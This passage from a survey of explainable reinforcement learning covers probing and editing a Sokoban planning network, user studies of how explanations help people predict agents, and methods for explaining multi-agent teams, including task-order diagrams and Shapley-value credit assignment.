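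This makes the smallest change that raises the answer's score to a chosen level α, and changes nothing if the score is already that high. A second step sets the scores of the other directions to zero. In the two-number example, an edit towards "never" with α = 3 adds 2.5 to the second number, and setting the score for "right" to zero then leaves (0, 3).

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Successful edits, average | Successful edits, best case |
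|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

For the boxes, "best case" means that the edit worked for at least one of the three alternative directions without getting a box stuck. The gap between 49% and 82% is partly because the agent often resisted pushes that would ruin the level. When the researchers stopped editing, it usually returned to a better plan.

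The results for the next box to move are the clearest warning against relying on probes alone. The probe predicted the next box better than it predicted the agent's direction, but editing the network's representation of that box almost never changed what the agent did. The probe results in the first column alone might have led someone to explain the agent's moves by a decision about which box comes next. The low figures for editing don't prove that the network doesn't use this information, because Taufeeque and colleagues edited only one square at a time. The rest of the network still held the old plan and may have overridden the change.

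The agent's direction had a success rate of 7% here and over 90% in Bush and colleagues' levels. The two figures are not directly comparable because the experiments used different agents, levels and edits. Later work on the network suggests that the agent's planned path only matters while the agent isn't pushing a box. This may also help explain the gap, since the tests on hard levels included moves with and without a push.

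### Why the agent walks in circles

At the start of a level, the agent that uses this same network sometimes walks in a circle and returns to where it began without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues proposed that it does this to gain time to finish its plan, even though each step lowers its reward by 0.1. They tested the idea in several ways.

Giving the agent six extra steps to update its network before the first move raised its success rate by 4.7% on levels of medium difficulty. Without them, in the levels it could solve only with the extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. The extra steps also eliminated about 75% of the circles the agent walked early in a level, as expected if it walks in circles to gain time.

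The researchers also made the agent stand still when it was about to walk in a circle, for as many steps as the circle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more. Probes showed that the agent's plans were worse at the start of a circle than at comparable moments in other games (an F1 score of 51% against 68%) and improved faster during the circle (by 0.96 percentage points per step against 0.60).

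Finally, the researchers trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. These agents replaced many of the circling steps with standing still. Some circles remained, so a minority of them may be accidental.

These experiments could have disproved the explanation. If the circles had come from poor training, the agent would have kept circling when given extra time, and it would not have switched to waiting when the penalty for waiting was reduced. Watching the agent would have shown only that it went in circles early in a level.

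### How the network extends a route

Probes show that a plan exists, but not how the network builds it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined the weights of the network from the 2024 study to learn how. It found that the plan can be read without probes, because individual channels hold parts of it. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right.

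| What the channels hold | Number |
|---|---|
| Planned movements of boxes | 20 |
| Planned movements of the agent | 10 |
| Combinations of planned movements | 29 |
| The agent's next move | 8 |
| Mainly the positions of targets | 8 |
| No clear meaning | 21 |

They call the first 59 "path channels". Some are short-term and hold moves for roughly the next ten steps, while others are long-term and hold later moves, so the network can store two different plans for the same square. Once a box has crossed the square in one direction, the later move passes from the long-term channel to a short-term one.

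The network builds a route with kernels, small grids of weights that calculate each square's new numbers from those of its neighbours. Suppose a box is on the first of four squares in a row and the target is on the fourth. The process is roughly this:

1. Kernels that respond to the image switch on "box right" at the first square, where the box is, and at the third, just before the target.
2. Other kernels extend the route by one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Both reach the second square, and the route is complete.
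3. Negative numbers at the box and the target stop the route from growing any further.

Straight extensions are stronger than turns, so a route normally continues straight until something blocks it. A wall produces a negative number, which the same kernels pass back along the route. This erases the route's last few steps and lets another route grow. If there are two routes for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

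Knowing the mechanism let the researchers make more specific predictions than "the agent plans". If negative numbers at walls cause the network to abandon a blocked route, making them positive should prevent that. After this change, the network drew a route straight through a wall in one large level. Across 512 levels, the change preserved the failing route in 85% of cases in the long-term channels, but only 49% in the short-term ones, where negative numbers also have other functions.

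The researchers also tested why the agent prefers short routes. The agent might value them more because each step reduces its reward, or a short route might win simply because it is the first to connect in the network. To separate these explanations, the researchers wrote two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both needed two more squares to reach the target, the agent chose the longer route. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, it chose the shorter route.

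The experiment used a single specially built level, but it shows how access to the network can answer a question that behaviour alone does not. In ordinary play, an agent that values short routes behaves just like one that takes whichever route its network completes first. The difference matters only in unusual conditions, such as when someone tampers with the agent's memory.

Another prediction concerned large levels. The network had trained on small boards, and on larger ones its route signals faded before they met. In a zigzag corridor, it failed on boards larger than 15 × 15. When the researchers multiplied the weights that carry routes forward by 1.2, the agent solved zigzag levels up to 25 × 25. Larger increases could make the network's activity chaotic.

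### How much of the network this explains

Taufeeque and colleagues tested their labels by erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step, which reduced the share of levels the agent solved by 58%. Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way reduced it by 10%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41%. So most but not all of the memory needed for planning is in the path channels.

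Edits to the box channels changed the agent's action in 86% of cases, compared with 82% for the earlier probe. For the agent's movements, the figures were 53% and 21%. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the probes had also picked up channels that merely change along with the plan. A probe is trained to predict, so it can use channels that don't affect any decision.

The labels describe the channels' activity only approximately. The researchers tried to predict each channel's activity from the positions of objects and the agent's later moves. The predictions correlated with the actual activity at 0.66 for the box channels and 0.51 for the agent channels, but also at 0.40 for the unlabeled channels. The researchers regard these figures as lower limits, because a yes-or-no description of future moves leaves out rejected plans and differences in strength.

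Some of the agent's decisions remain unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first to save steps, and nobody knows how the network decides when to switch. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can also change its plan for no apparent reason. Even with every weight available, researchers might therefore still be unable to explain why the agent chose one box before another.

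This work focused on a network with 1.29 million weights and 96 channels, and built on earlier studies that had already located the plan. The researchers inspected every channel by hand, then wrote an automatic method that found similar channels and kernels in four more networks with the same design. On the original network, the method found three of the four channels that mark the next move at the agent's position, and its F1 score for the box and agent channels was 74%. It searches for types of channel that people had already discovered, so it could not have replaced the first manual inspection.

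### What each kind of test can refute

Changing the game can refute a claim about what an agent responds to, even if nobody understands the network. If Atrey and colleagues had found that changing the displayed score didn't affect the agent's play, they would have ruled out the idea that it used the score. Their tests are harder to interpret when the outcome is a second saliency map, because a surprising result may be due to the agent or to the map. Measuring the agent's actions avoids that problem, but several internal mechanisms could still produce the same response.

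Changing the network can refute claims about how it works. If editing the arrows had worked no better than random changes, Bush and colleagues would have had to abandon the idea that the arrows guide the agent. A successful edit is stronger evidence than a failed one, since an edit can fail because it was too weak, was in the wrong place or damaged something else. But success doesn't show that the network always works this way, because the edit may create activity that would never occur in normal play.

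Both approaches depend on someone guessing correctly what to look for. Sokoban makes this unusually easy, because almost everything that matters about a plan is which way each box will go from each square. The possible steps are much harder to list for a household robot or a program that writes software. If the Sokoban network had stored its plans in a form that nobody thought to look for, the probes would have found nothing, and concluding that it had no plan would have been wrong.

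There is less evidence for other kinds of agent. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a Sokoban-playing network without a memory and in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues caution that other designs and games may lead to quite different algorithms. In their view, existing explanations of language models cover larger networks but simpler algorithms, and the broadest of these explanations holds only for the prompts its researchers studied.

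## Experiments on whether explanations help people

Changing the game or the network can show whether an explanation is true, while studies with people can test whether anyone can use it. Studies with people are fairly rare. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) notes that Milani and colleagues found them in only 16 of the 74 papers they surveyed (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning).

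### What a study can measure

Some studies give participants a task with a right answer, such as predicting the agent's next action, identifying the goal it learned to pursue, or finding out why it failed. The researchers know the answer because they can run the agent, and because they chose its reward or tampered with its surroundings. Other studies ask participants to rate, usually from 1 to 5, how satisfied they are with an explanation or how much they trust the agent.

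Participants' ratings of an explanation may not match their performance on these tasks, because they can only judge how the explanation seems to them. More trust also isn't always better. If a blackjack agent overestimates its chance of going bust, a good explanation should lower people's trust in it.

### Identifying the goals of Ms. Pac-Man agents

Towers and colleagues tested whether people can tell what an agent wants. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts, and can eat the ghosts for a short time after swallowing an energy pill. The researchers trained four agents in the same maze with different rewards:

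- 1 for each dot eaten
- 1 for each energy pill and each ghost eaten
- 0.5 for each time step survived
- −0.5 for each time step survived, so that the agent does best by losing a life quickly

The experiment had 100 participants, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in online studies. Each answered 16 questions, four for each of four kinds of explanation. A question showed a situation from the game with an explanation of the agent's decision, and the participant chose one of the four goals. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

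The four kinds of explanation were a video of the agent in a similar situation during training, a text and graph of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps, a sentence stating its next action, and a SARFA saliency map. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale. In the table, "confident" covers the top two points and "unconfident" the bottom two.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Share of answers given confidently | Confident answers that were correct | Unconfident answers that were correct |
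|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video from training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 38% |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 35% |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 33% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 18% |

Only the videos gave results clearly above chance for all four goals. The 34.9% for expected rewards is mostly due to one goal. Participants were right 50.5% of the time about the agent whose goal was to lose a life, presumably because it was the only one with negative expected rewards, and were close to chance on the other three.

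Participants who saw the next-action sentence also identified the survival goal correctly 46.5% of the time, but this may partly reflect a preference for that answer. Across all the agent's goals, they chose survival for 144 of their 400 answers and energy pills and ghosts for only 59. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe the agent was trying to survive or eat dots. GPT-4 made a similar assumption about the rescue agents, which it expected to clear rubble straight away.

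The videos may have succeeded because participants could recognise the agent's goal by watching it play. The study had no group that watched an ordinary clip of the agent and no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether finding a similar moment from training added anything to watching the agent for longer.

Participants' confidence rose with their accuracy for the videos, but confident answers based on the next-action sentence were right no more often than unconfident ones. Participants also rated how well they had understood each kind of explanation. The next-action sentence scored 3.50 out of 5, almost the same as the videos at 3.56, although it led to far fewer correct answers. The expected rewards came second for accuracy and last in every rating. The most successful participant got only nine of the 16 questions right.

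### Why the saliency maps misled people

For each of the four goals, the most common answer from people who saw a saliency map was wrong. They tended to think that the agent that ate dots was hunting ghosts, and that the agent that hunted ghosts was trying to survive. In 37 of 100 answers about the agent that was trying to lose a life, people gave eating dots as its goal.

Towers and colleagues suggest that a map helps only if the things the network relies on for a goal are the ones the viewer thinks matter for it. A nearby ghost, for example, matters whether the agent's goal is to survive or to die. A map may mark the ghost in both cases, but it doesn't show whether the agent is heading towards the ghost or away from it. The viewer has to guess the goal, and naturally guesses one that a person would have.

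The evidence for a consistent misreading is stronger for some goals than for others. Guessing would put about 25 of 100 answers on each option, so 37 is noticeably high, but guessing could easily produce the overall accuracy of 22.5%. SARFA was at a disadvantage because it explains a single move and the question was about the whole game. The result is good evidence that people can't read an agent's goal from these maps, but it doesn't show whether the maps help with other tasks.

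*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), an earlier study with a Pac-Man agent, reported better results with an easier task. Participants watched a clip and judged whether a saliency map belonged to it. Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second. Participants could do this just by recognising the same objects in the clip and the map, without knowing the agent's goal.

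### Studies in which explanations helped

Madumal and colleagues generated explanations from a graph of cause and effect and tested them on 120 people recruited through Amazon's crowd-work site Mechanical Turk. Participants watched five clips of an agent playing StarCraft II and could ask why it took an action or why it didn't take another. They then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned 0.

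The group with causal explanations scored 10.90 out of 16 on average, and the group with no explanation scored 8.53. A third group learned which quantities an action was likely to increase, and scored 8.97. Answering "I don't know" every time would have earned 8. People must rarely have chosen that answer, because the scores barely changed when the researchers gave no points for it. The averages therefore correspond to about 5.5 correct predictions out of eight with causal explanations and 4.2 with no explanation.

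About one more correct prediction in eight is a real but modest gain, and it may not come from understanding the agent, since the graph describes the game. Most participants knew little about StarCraft II, rating their experience at 2.02 out of 5 on average. Someone who learns the game can better predict what a competent player will do without knowing how that player decides.

Language models can also write explanations that help with prediction. Zhang and colleagues showed 29 people, mostly university students, animations of the hand-written rescue agents. Participants predicted an agent's next move, read an explanation of its latest move and predicted again. The explanations came from a language model given the path through a decision tree, a language model given recorded examples of behaviour, a fixed template that put the path into words, or a human expert.

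Participants' predictions were significantly better with the language model's explanations of the path than with no explanation, the recorded examples or the template. The paper's main text and appendix list the effect sizes for different comparisons, but in both, the odds of a correct prediction were at least four times as high with the language model's explanations. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between the language model's explanations and the expert's, but with so few participants they could have missed a moderate difference.

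They also asked participants to mark false statements and faulty reasoning. The marks had no significant relationship with the actual errors. The researchers conclude that people can't reliably detect such errors, but their data is too limited to support this. The odds that someone marked an explanation were 1.6 times as high if it contained an error, but the uncertainty range runs from about 0.25 to 10 times. It's still worrying that errors usually had no clear effect on how helpful people found an explanation.

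The largest improvement came from a study of failures. Singh and colleagues showed 70 people from Prolific videos of the coffee-making agents in kitchens that the researchers had altered. Everyone also saw four snapshots from each video, and 37 of the participants saw a generated picture of what the agent had expected beside each snapshot. Participants explained each failure by choosing one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

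| Change to the kitchen | Correct with expected pictures | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| Essential object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Essential object removed | 84% | 42% |
| Essential object blocked | 62% | 27% |
| Non-essential object removed | 27% | 3% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

Participants who saw the pictures took no longer to answer and found the task less demanding. The hardest case involved an object that the recipe doesn't need, which few people would suspect. The pictures raised accuracy in that case, but nearly three-quarters of the people who saw them still answered incorrectly.

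### Why the results differ

Each agent in the coffee study had trained in a single kitchen, so participants could find the cause by comparing the generated picture of that kitchen with the snapshot. A photograph of the kitchen before the change might have helped them just as much, but the comparison group didn't receive one. The study therefore shows that knowing what the agent expected helps people, but not that they need a world model to find that out.

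The apparent size of the benefit also depends on the comparison. The pictures in the coffee study added 38 percentage points compared with having only the video and snapshots, but would seem to add 59 compared with guessing. The Ms. Pac-Man study compares people only with guessing, so its accuracies include whatever people could work out from the game situation alone.

Results can even differ between two tasks in the same study. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) invited 124 people with no AI training to a two-hour laboratory session. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it always had to attack one of four quarters of a map. One group saw reward bars, which break down the agent's value for each action by type of reward. Another saw saliency maps, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At each of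 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target, then saw its choice and any explanation assigned to their group. At the end, they described in their own words how the agent made its decisions.

The group that saw both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than the group that saw neither. People who saw reward bars, with or without maps, also did significantly better than those who didn't (*p* = 0.012). The same comparison for maps gave weaker evidence of a benefit (*p* = 0.086).

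Part of this advantage may come from the scoring. One of the main points that earned credit was that the agent tries to maximise its score, and the researchers had told participants that the bars showed the AI's prediction of its future score. But the bars also revealed a less obvious error in the agent's estimates. The agent had sometimes attacked its own side at random during training, and its estimates still included penalties for this, although the finished agent avoided such attacks whenever it had another option. Eight participants noticed the error, and all of them had seen the bars.

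Participants' predictions, however, didn't improve over the 14 decisions in any group. In three situations, people with both explanations predicted worst and those with neither predicted best. Some participants tried to take everything they had seen into account, while people without explanations could apply a simple rule, such as that the agent attacks the weakest enemy. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

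A simple game can hide or exaggerate the value of an explanation. In four of the 14 situations, at least 75% of the people without explanations predicted correctly, which left little room for improvement. In others, the agent did something few people expected. When it attacked an enemy elsewhere instead of saving a friend, 77% of participants predicted incorrectly, and most of those who were right had seen reward bars. Averaging over all the situations would have hidden both patterns.

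### Tests with right answers

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers too often call an explanation successful because people rated it highly. They propose judging explanations by what people can do with them. Some of their tests suit engineers looking for faults, and others suit people who work alongside an agent.

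| Test | What participants do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Predict one or more moves | Can be easy to guess, and reveals little about plans that take hundreds of moves |
| Goal | Choose the agent's goal from a list | Requires several agents trained with different rewards |
| Sub-goal | Predict what the agent will try to achieve next | Researchers have no agreed definition of a sub-goal |
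| Counterfactual | Find a change that would make the agent act differently | Checking for the smallest change takes a lot of computing |
| Shared task | Work with the agent towards a high score | A team can succeed without explanations |
| Conflict | Try not to get in the agent's way | Hard to measure |

They suggest recording how long people take as well, though times vary a lot for unrelated reasons.

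An explanation can reveal the answer to some of these tests. If it names the agent's next action, researchers can't test it by asking people to predict that action. A counterfactual explanation often contains the change that participants would have to find. In these cases, researchers have to leave out part of the explanation or ask a different question. The language-model explanations of the rescue agents come close to having this problem. Someone who reads that an engineer is going south to reach the rubble two rooms away can fairly easily work out its next move. That is useful to a person who works with the engineer, but predicting the move is then a weak test of whether they understand its strategy.

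Gyevnar and Towers also want every study to include a group that gets no explanation or only a description of the agent's next action. The Ms. Pac-Man study included a sentence describing the next action, which can serve as a rough baseline. The videos scored 24 percentage points above it, the expected rewards scored six points above it, and the saliency maps scored below it.

Several experiments support their case against relying on ratings. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), explanations that people could act on significantly improved their performance, but were rated no higher than placebo explanations, which have the form of a reason but give no useful information, or no explanation at all. In Madumal and colleagues' study, participants given causal explanations predicted better than those given none, but didn't give significantly higher ratings for understanding or trust.

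Preferences can mislead in the same way. Zhang and colleagues' participants liked explanations based on recorded examples about as much as those based on the tree's path, although the path-based ones led to better predictions. In interviews, some said they liked an explanation they knew didn't match the agent's strategy, because it could have been true of another agent. Participants also preferred the human expert's explanations to the language model's, although both led to similar predictions.

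The coffee study is an exception, since satisfaction and trust rose along with accuracy. But every agent in it had failed at its task, so it's not obvious that more trust was a good outcome. It makes sense to trust a helpful report about a bad agent, but not to trust the agent more because of it. The researchers describe the result as trust in the agent, but at least one of the survey's statements was about "the tool", which participants may have taken to mean the report they were reading.

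Gyevnar and Towers would keep ratings alongside the objective tests. Comparing the two can identify people who are sure of a wrong answer. These people may be worse off than those who received no explanation. Towers and colleagues report that two earlier studies of agents trained with different rewards also found high confidence and poor performance. One of these studies tested the counterfactual images of GANterfactual-RL.

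### Who takes part

Researchers can recruit a hundred people quickly on crowd-work sites, but not all of them pay attention. Madumal and colleagues excluded people who couldn't identify the agent's actions, spent only a few seconds on the explanations, or answered with gibberish. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a similar study that excluded six participants who wrote gibberish or answers of fewer than three words.

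The Ms. Pac-Man study tested whether people understood the instructions, but did not check their attention afterwards. Half of the participants took about 14 minutes or less to learn four kinds of explanation and answer all the questions. Some wrote that the task or the explanations had confused them. Haste and unclear instructions may therefore partly explain the poor results. Towers and colleagues say they would improve the descriptions and add attention checks if they ran the study again. These changes would matter most for the expected-reward explanations, which require some idea of how agents learn.

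Crowd workers also differ from the people who would need such explanations in practice. An engineer repairing an agent could spend days on a single decision and combine several methods. But experts are harder to recruit in large numbers. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, tested eight people with at least seven years' experience of strategy games. The experts got all eight predictions right when they had a cause-and-effect graph for the current situation, and four out of eight when they had numerical importance scores for each feature and could look back at earlier situations. The researchers call the study exploratory. One expert mistook a loop in the graph for a contradiction until the experimenter explained that it represented a trade-off between two types of unit.

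Expertise can also make explanations less necessary. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), experienced gamers played alongside an agent. Those who received spoken or written explanations scored 114 on average, compared with 125 for those who received none. Scores rose about twice as fast from session to session with explanations. Neither difference was statistically significant.

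## Reconstructing the decisions of agents trained to act as a team

An explanation of a single agent can start from one policy and one sequence of moves, but a team under decentralised execution has a separate policy for every agent. Boggess (2025), in *Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, points out that no agent has a complete view of the environment, so an explanation may be incomplete. It may also combine the agents' records into behaviour that never occurred.

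Combining the records is difficult because the agents have no common clock. One robot's record shows the order of its own tasks, but not whether they came before or after another robot's. Agents also often share one reward. If four robots all receive a reward whenever any of them delivers a parcel, the reward doesn't show whose actions earned it.

Boggess built a model of the joint behaviour of centrally controlled agents from recorded runs and used it to explain the decisions of teams of up to 19 agents. Decentralised agents have no joint policy to model, so Boggess and colleagues developed a different method for them.

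### Putting the tasks in order

The method starts with a list of the tasks that each agent finished in one run. It merges the lists into a Hasse diagram, a graph whose arrows show which tasks came before which. Suppose three rescue robots leave these records:

| Robot | Finished tasks, in order |
|---|---|
| 1 | Clear the obstacle, rescue the victim |
| 2 | Rescue the victim, check the stairs |
| 3 | Fight the fire, check the stairs |

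Robots 1 and 2 rescued the victim together, and robots 2 and 3 checked the stairs together. The method assumes that a joint task ends at the same moment for everyone involved, so joint tasks tie the separate lists together. It builds the diagram as follows:

1. Robot 1's list gives an arrow from the start to the obstacle and another from the obstacle to the victim.
2. Robot 2's list gives an arrow from the start to the victim and another from the victim to the stairs.
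3. Robot 3's list gives an arrow from the start to the fire and another from the fire to the stairs.
4. The method deletes any arrow that a longer route makes redundant. The arrow from the start to the victim goes, because there is already a route through the obstacle.

The finished diagram has two routes to the stairs, one through the obstacle and the victim, and the other through the fire. The robots put out the fire before they checked the stairs, but the diagram doesn't show whether they put it out before, between or after the obstacle and victim tasks.

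Boggess and colleagues prove that every route in such a diagram preserves the order of each agent's tasks, and that each agent's full list of tasks appears on at least one route. The diagram therefore faithfully records the order of events, but it does not show what in robot 1's network sent it to the obstacle.

### What must and what may have come first

A user can also ask when robots 1 and 2 rescue the victim. To answer, the method collects diagrams from many simulated runs, checks which tasks have a known order relative to the rescue, and marks the rest as uncertain. It then describes each point in the diagrams with a list of true-or-false values, such as whether the robots have cleared the obstacle. The Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard procedure for simplifying logical formulas, finds the shortest condition that separates the rescues from the other points.

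A template turns the result into a sentence, with "must" for certain conditions and "may" for uncertain ones. In the example, the robots must clear the obstacle before the rescue, and they may also need to fight the fire. A similar method answers questions about why something did not happen. If someone asks why the robots don't rescue the victim when they have only fought the fire, the answer is that the obstacle is still there.

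The word "must" is stronger than the evidence for it. Robot 1 may clear the obstacle first in every simulated run even if it could reach the victim without doing so. The answer would still be "must", because the method relies only on what happened in the runs and doesn't test what would happen if the robot skipped the task. The method's answers about what happens next have a similar weakness, since they present a task as certain if it directly followed in even one run.

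"May" expresses doubt about whether the fire came first and whether the rescue depended on it at all. Synchronised clocks would settle only the first question.

### The warehouse with no certain conditions

Boggess and colleagues compared their method with a method designed for single agents. That method draws a separate policy graph for each agent and merges the answers from all the graphs. The table shows results for the largest version of each of four simulated tasks. A "point" is a task or situation in the diagram or graph, and the conditions are the ones given in answers to "when" questions.

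| Simulation | Agents, tasks | Points: diagram | Points: policy graphs | "Must" conditions | "May" conditions | Conditions from policy graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9, 7 | 8 | 534 | 9 | 2 | 54 |
| Foraging for food | 9, 9 | 10 | 723 | 13 | 11 | 104 |
| Warehouse | 4, 19 | 20 | 1,274 | 0 | 153 | 267 |
| Opening doors for others | 7, 6 | 7 | 265 | 8 | 3 | 20 |

The diagrams are much smaller than the policy graphs, but each diagram covers only one run, while the policy graphs cover all 100. In search and rescue, every run produced a different diagram, so showing all of them would take about 800 points, more than the 534 in the policy graphs. Boggess and colleagues suggest showing the most frequent diagram, but that doesn't help here because no diagram occurs more than once.

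In the warehouse, the method found 153 conditions that might have to hold before a delivery, but none that definitely had to. The policy graphs gave 267 conditions and presented all of them as certain, because policy graphs cannot represent uncertainty about order. Boggess and colleagues attribute their result to the robots' highly asynchronous behaviour.

The size of the diagrams fits this explanation. They have 20 points and 19 arrows, so exactly one arrow leads to each task, as it would if four robots each worked through a separate list. Without joint tasks to connect the lists, it is almost never possible to tell whether one robot's task came before or after another's. The door-opening diagrams also have one arrow for each task, but there the agents open doors that let others through, so the tasks probably form a single chain.

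This suggests that there is sometimes no team-level reason for when the team makes a delivery. Each robot may have had a good reason for each of its moves, but nobody decided the overall order, which resulted from how long each trip happened to take. Better records could establish that order, but not a collective reason for it if there was none.

The result doesn't prove that the robots ignored each other. One robot may have waited because another was blocking the aisle, and a list of finished tasks would not show this. A better test would be to hold back one robot in the simulator and watch the others. The problem is not limited to large teams, since a smaller warehouse with three robots and four tasks also had no certain conditions, although the robots there had trained separately.

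### Tests with people

Boggess and colleagues ran two studies in which every participant tried both methods. In the first, 20 people answered questions about which robots did which tasks and in what order. They got 4.25 out of 6 right on average with the new summaries and 3.1 with the policy graphs. Participants saw a table of who did what, a list of rules about order, and the three most frequent plans instead of the diagrams, so a clearer layout may explain part of the improvement.

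Participants rated the new summaries significantly higher for completeness but not for any of the other six qualities, such as understanding and trustworthiness. When they gave these ratings, they already knew how many questions they had answered correctly, so doing better with a summary evidently didn't make them like it much more.

In the second study, 21 people used the answers to "when", "why not" and "what" questions to predict what robots would do. They did much better with the new answers for all three types of question, and rated those answers higher for all seven qualities. But some questions were about which tasks could happen next, and only the new method lists tasks that may happen. The study therefore shows that people can read and use such information, but it is weaker evidence that they understood why the robots acted as they did.

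The second study's scenario had four robots and four tasks. Someone reading the answer for the large warehouse would face 153 conditions that might matter, which seems unlikely to help them predict the next delivery.

### Describing a team's tactics

A team's moves can also be condensed into a plan without working out which tasks depended on which. In *Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, Wai, Geng and colleagues (2024) did this for four tanks in StarCraft II. Their program stores the tanks' actions in a memory model, merges similar ones and removes repetitions. It reduced a winning game of 254 time steps to 26 entries, such as moving east or attacking a particular enemy.

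Wai and colleagues showed people videos of the games with and without these explanations and asked for ratings of clarity, usefulness and satisfaction. Overall agreement that the explanations were good was 86.67% in a simple scenario and 83.33% in a harder one. The study did not test whether anyone could predict the tanks' next move. The list describes what the tanks did but not the purpose of their actions.

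In *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics*, Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues (2025) reviewed explanation methods for teams, adapted several of them to simulated air combat, and showed what they produce there. They aimed to connect learned tactics to reasoning that military staff can follow, for use in planning and in training people. A merely plausible explanation could be especially harmful here, because a pilot may recognise a familiar manoeuvre and assume that the agent chose it for the usual reason.

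*MAVIPER* replaces the networks with decision trees that people can read. A simpler version, IVIPER, extracts each agent's tree separately. MAVIPER trains the trees together, because small errors matter more in a team. If two trees each copy their network correctly 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right only 81% of the time. In three simple simulated worlds, the jointly trained trees coordinated better than the separate ones. These tests measured how well the trees perform, which is weak evidence about the original networks, as it is for single-agent trees.

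### Dividing the credit for a shared reward

People who want to know how a team succeeded often ask how much each member contributed. One way to measure this is to remove a member and see how much reward the team loses. Suppose robot A has a lift, robots B and C can each steady a load, and a delivery earns a reward of 6 but requires A and at least one of the others. Removing A loses all 6. Removing only B or only C loses nothing, because the other can take over. This method therefore gives A all the credit, even though A couldn't deliver anything alone.

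The Shapley value gives a fairer split by considering every possible group. For agent *i* in a team *N* of *n* agents, it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[\,v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\,\big]$$

Here *S* is a group that doesn't include agent *i*, |*S*| is its size, and *v*(*S*) is the reward it earns. The term in brackets is what agent *i* adds to the group. If the agents join one at a time in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of *S* join before agent *i*. Averaging what agent *i* adds over every possible order therefore gives the same result.

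| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The three values add up to the team's reward of 6. B and C get equal shares because they are interchangeable, and A gets more because no other agent can replace it.

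The computation required grows quickly with the size of the team. Each agent is either in a group or not, so *n* agents can form 2ⁿ groups. That is 8 groups for three agents (including the empty one), 1,024 for ten and over a million for twenty. When chance affects the results, each group also has to run many times.

Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, reduced the computation needed by sampling. For each agent, they drew random groups, ran each group with and without the agent, and averaged the differences. With 1,000 samples per agent, this took about ten hours for a team of five on an ordinary processor. In a chase with three equally fast predators, the estimates differed from the exact values by 5% on average.

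They also applied it to Harvest, a game in which six agents pick apples without stripping the trees so bare that they stop producing. One agent had a value close to 0, and the researchers saw it wandering about and sometimes bumping into the edge of the map. After they removed the agent, the team's reward stayed at about 450. This supports the estimate less than it might seem to, because the estimate already comes from comparing groups with and without the agent.

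An explainer also has to decide how to simulate a missing agent. Most simulators expect an action from every agent, so Heuillet and colleagues tried making the missing one stand still, move at random or copy another agent's actions. In Harvest, the values from standing still and copying differed by 73 points on average, while those from copying and random moves differed by only about 20. An agent that copies another or moves at random can destroy trees, so the values from these two methods can also reflect damage done by the replacement. The researchers preferred standing still, but in a real warehouse a robot that stops in an aisle may do more damage than one that drives away.

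Heuillet and colleagues stress that the result is an average over many runs and can't explain a single run or action.

### Faster and more detailed estimates

Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, found a much cheaper measure. At each time step, they copy the simulation once for every agent and make that agent do nothing in its copy. An agent's importance is the average loss over *T* steps:

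$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r^t - r^t_{-i}\right)$$

The first reward is what the team actually received at step *t*, and the second is what it would have received if agent *i* had done nothing at that step. The number of copies grows in proportion to the number of agents, so twenty agents need twenty copies instead of a million groups.

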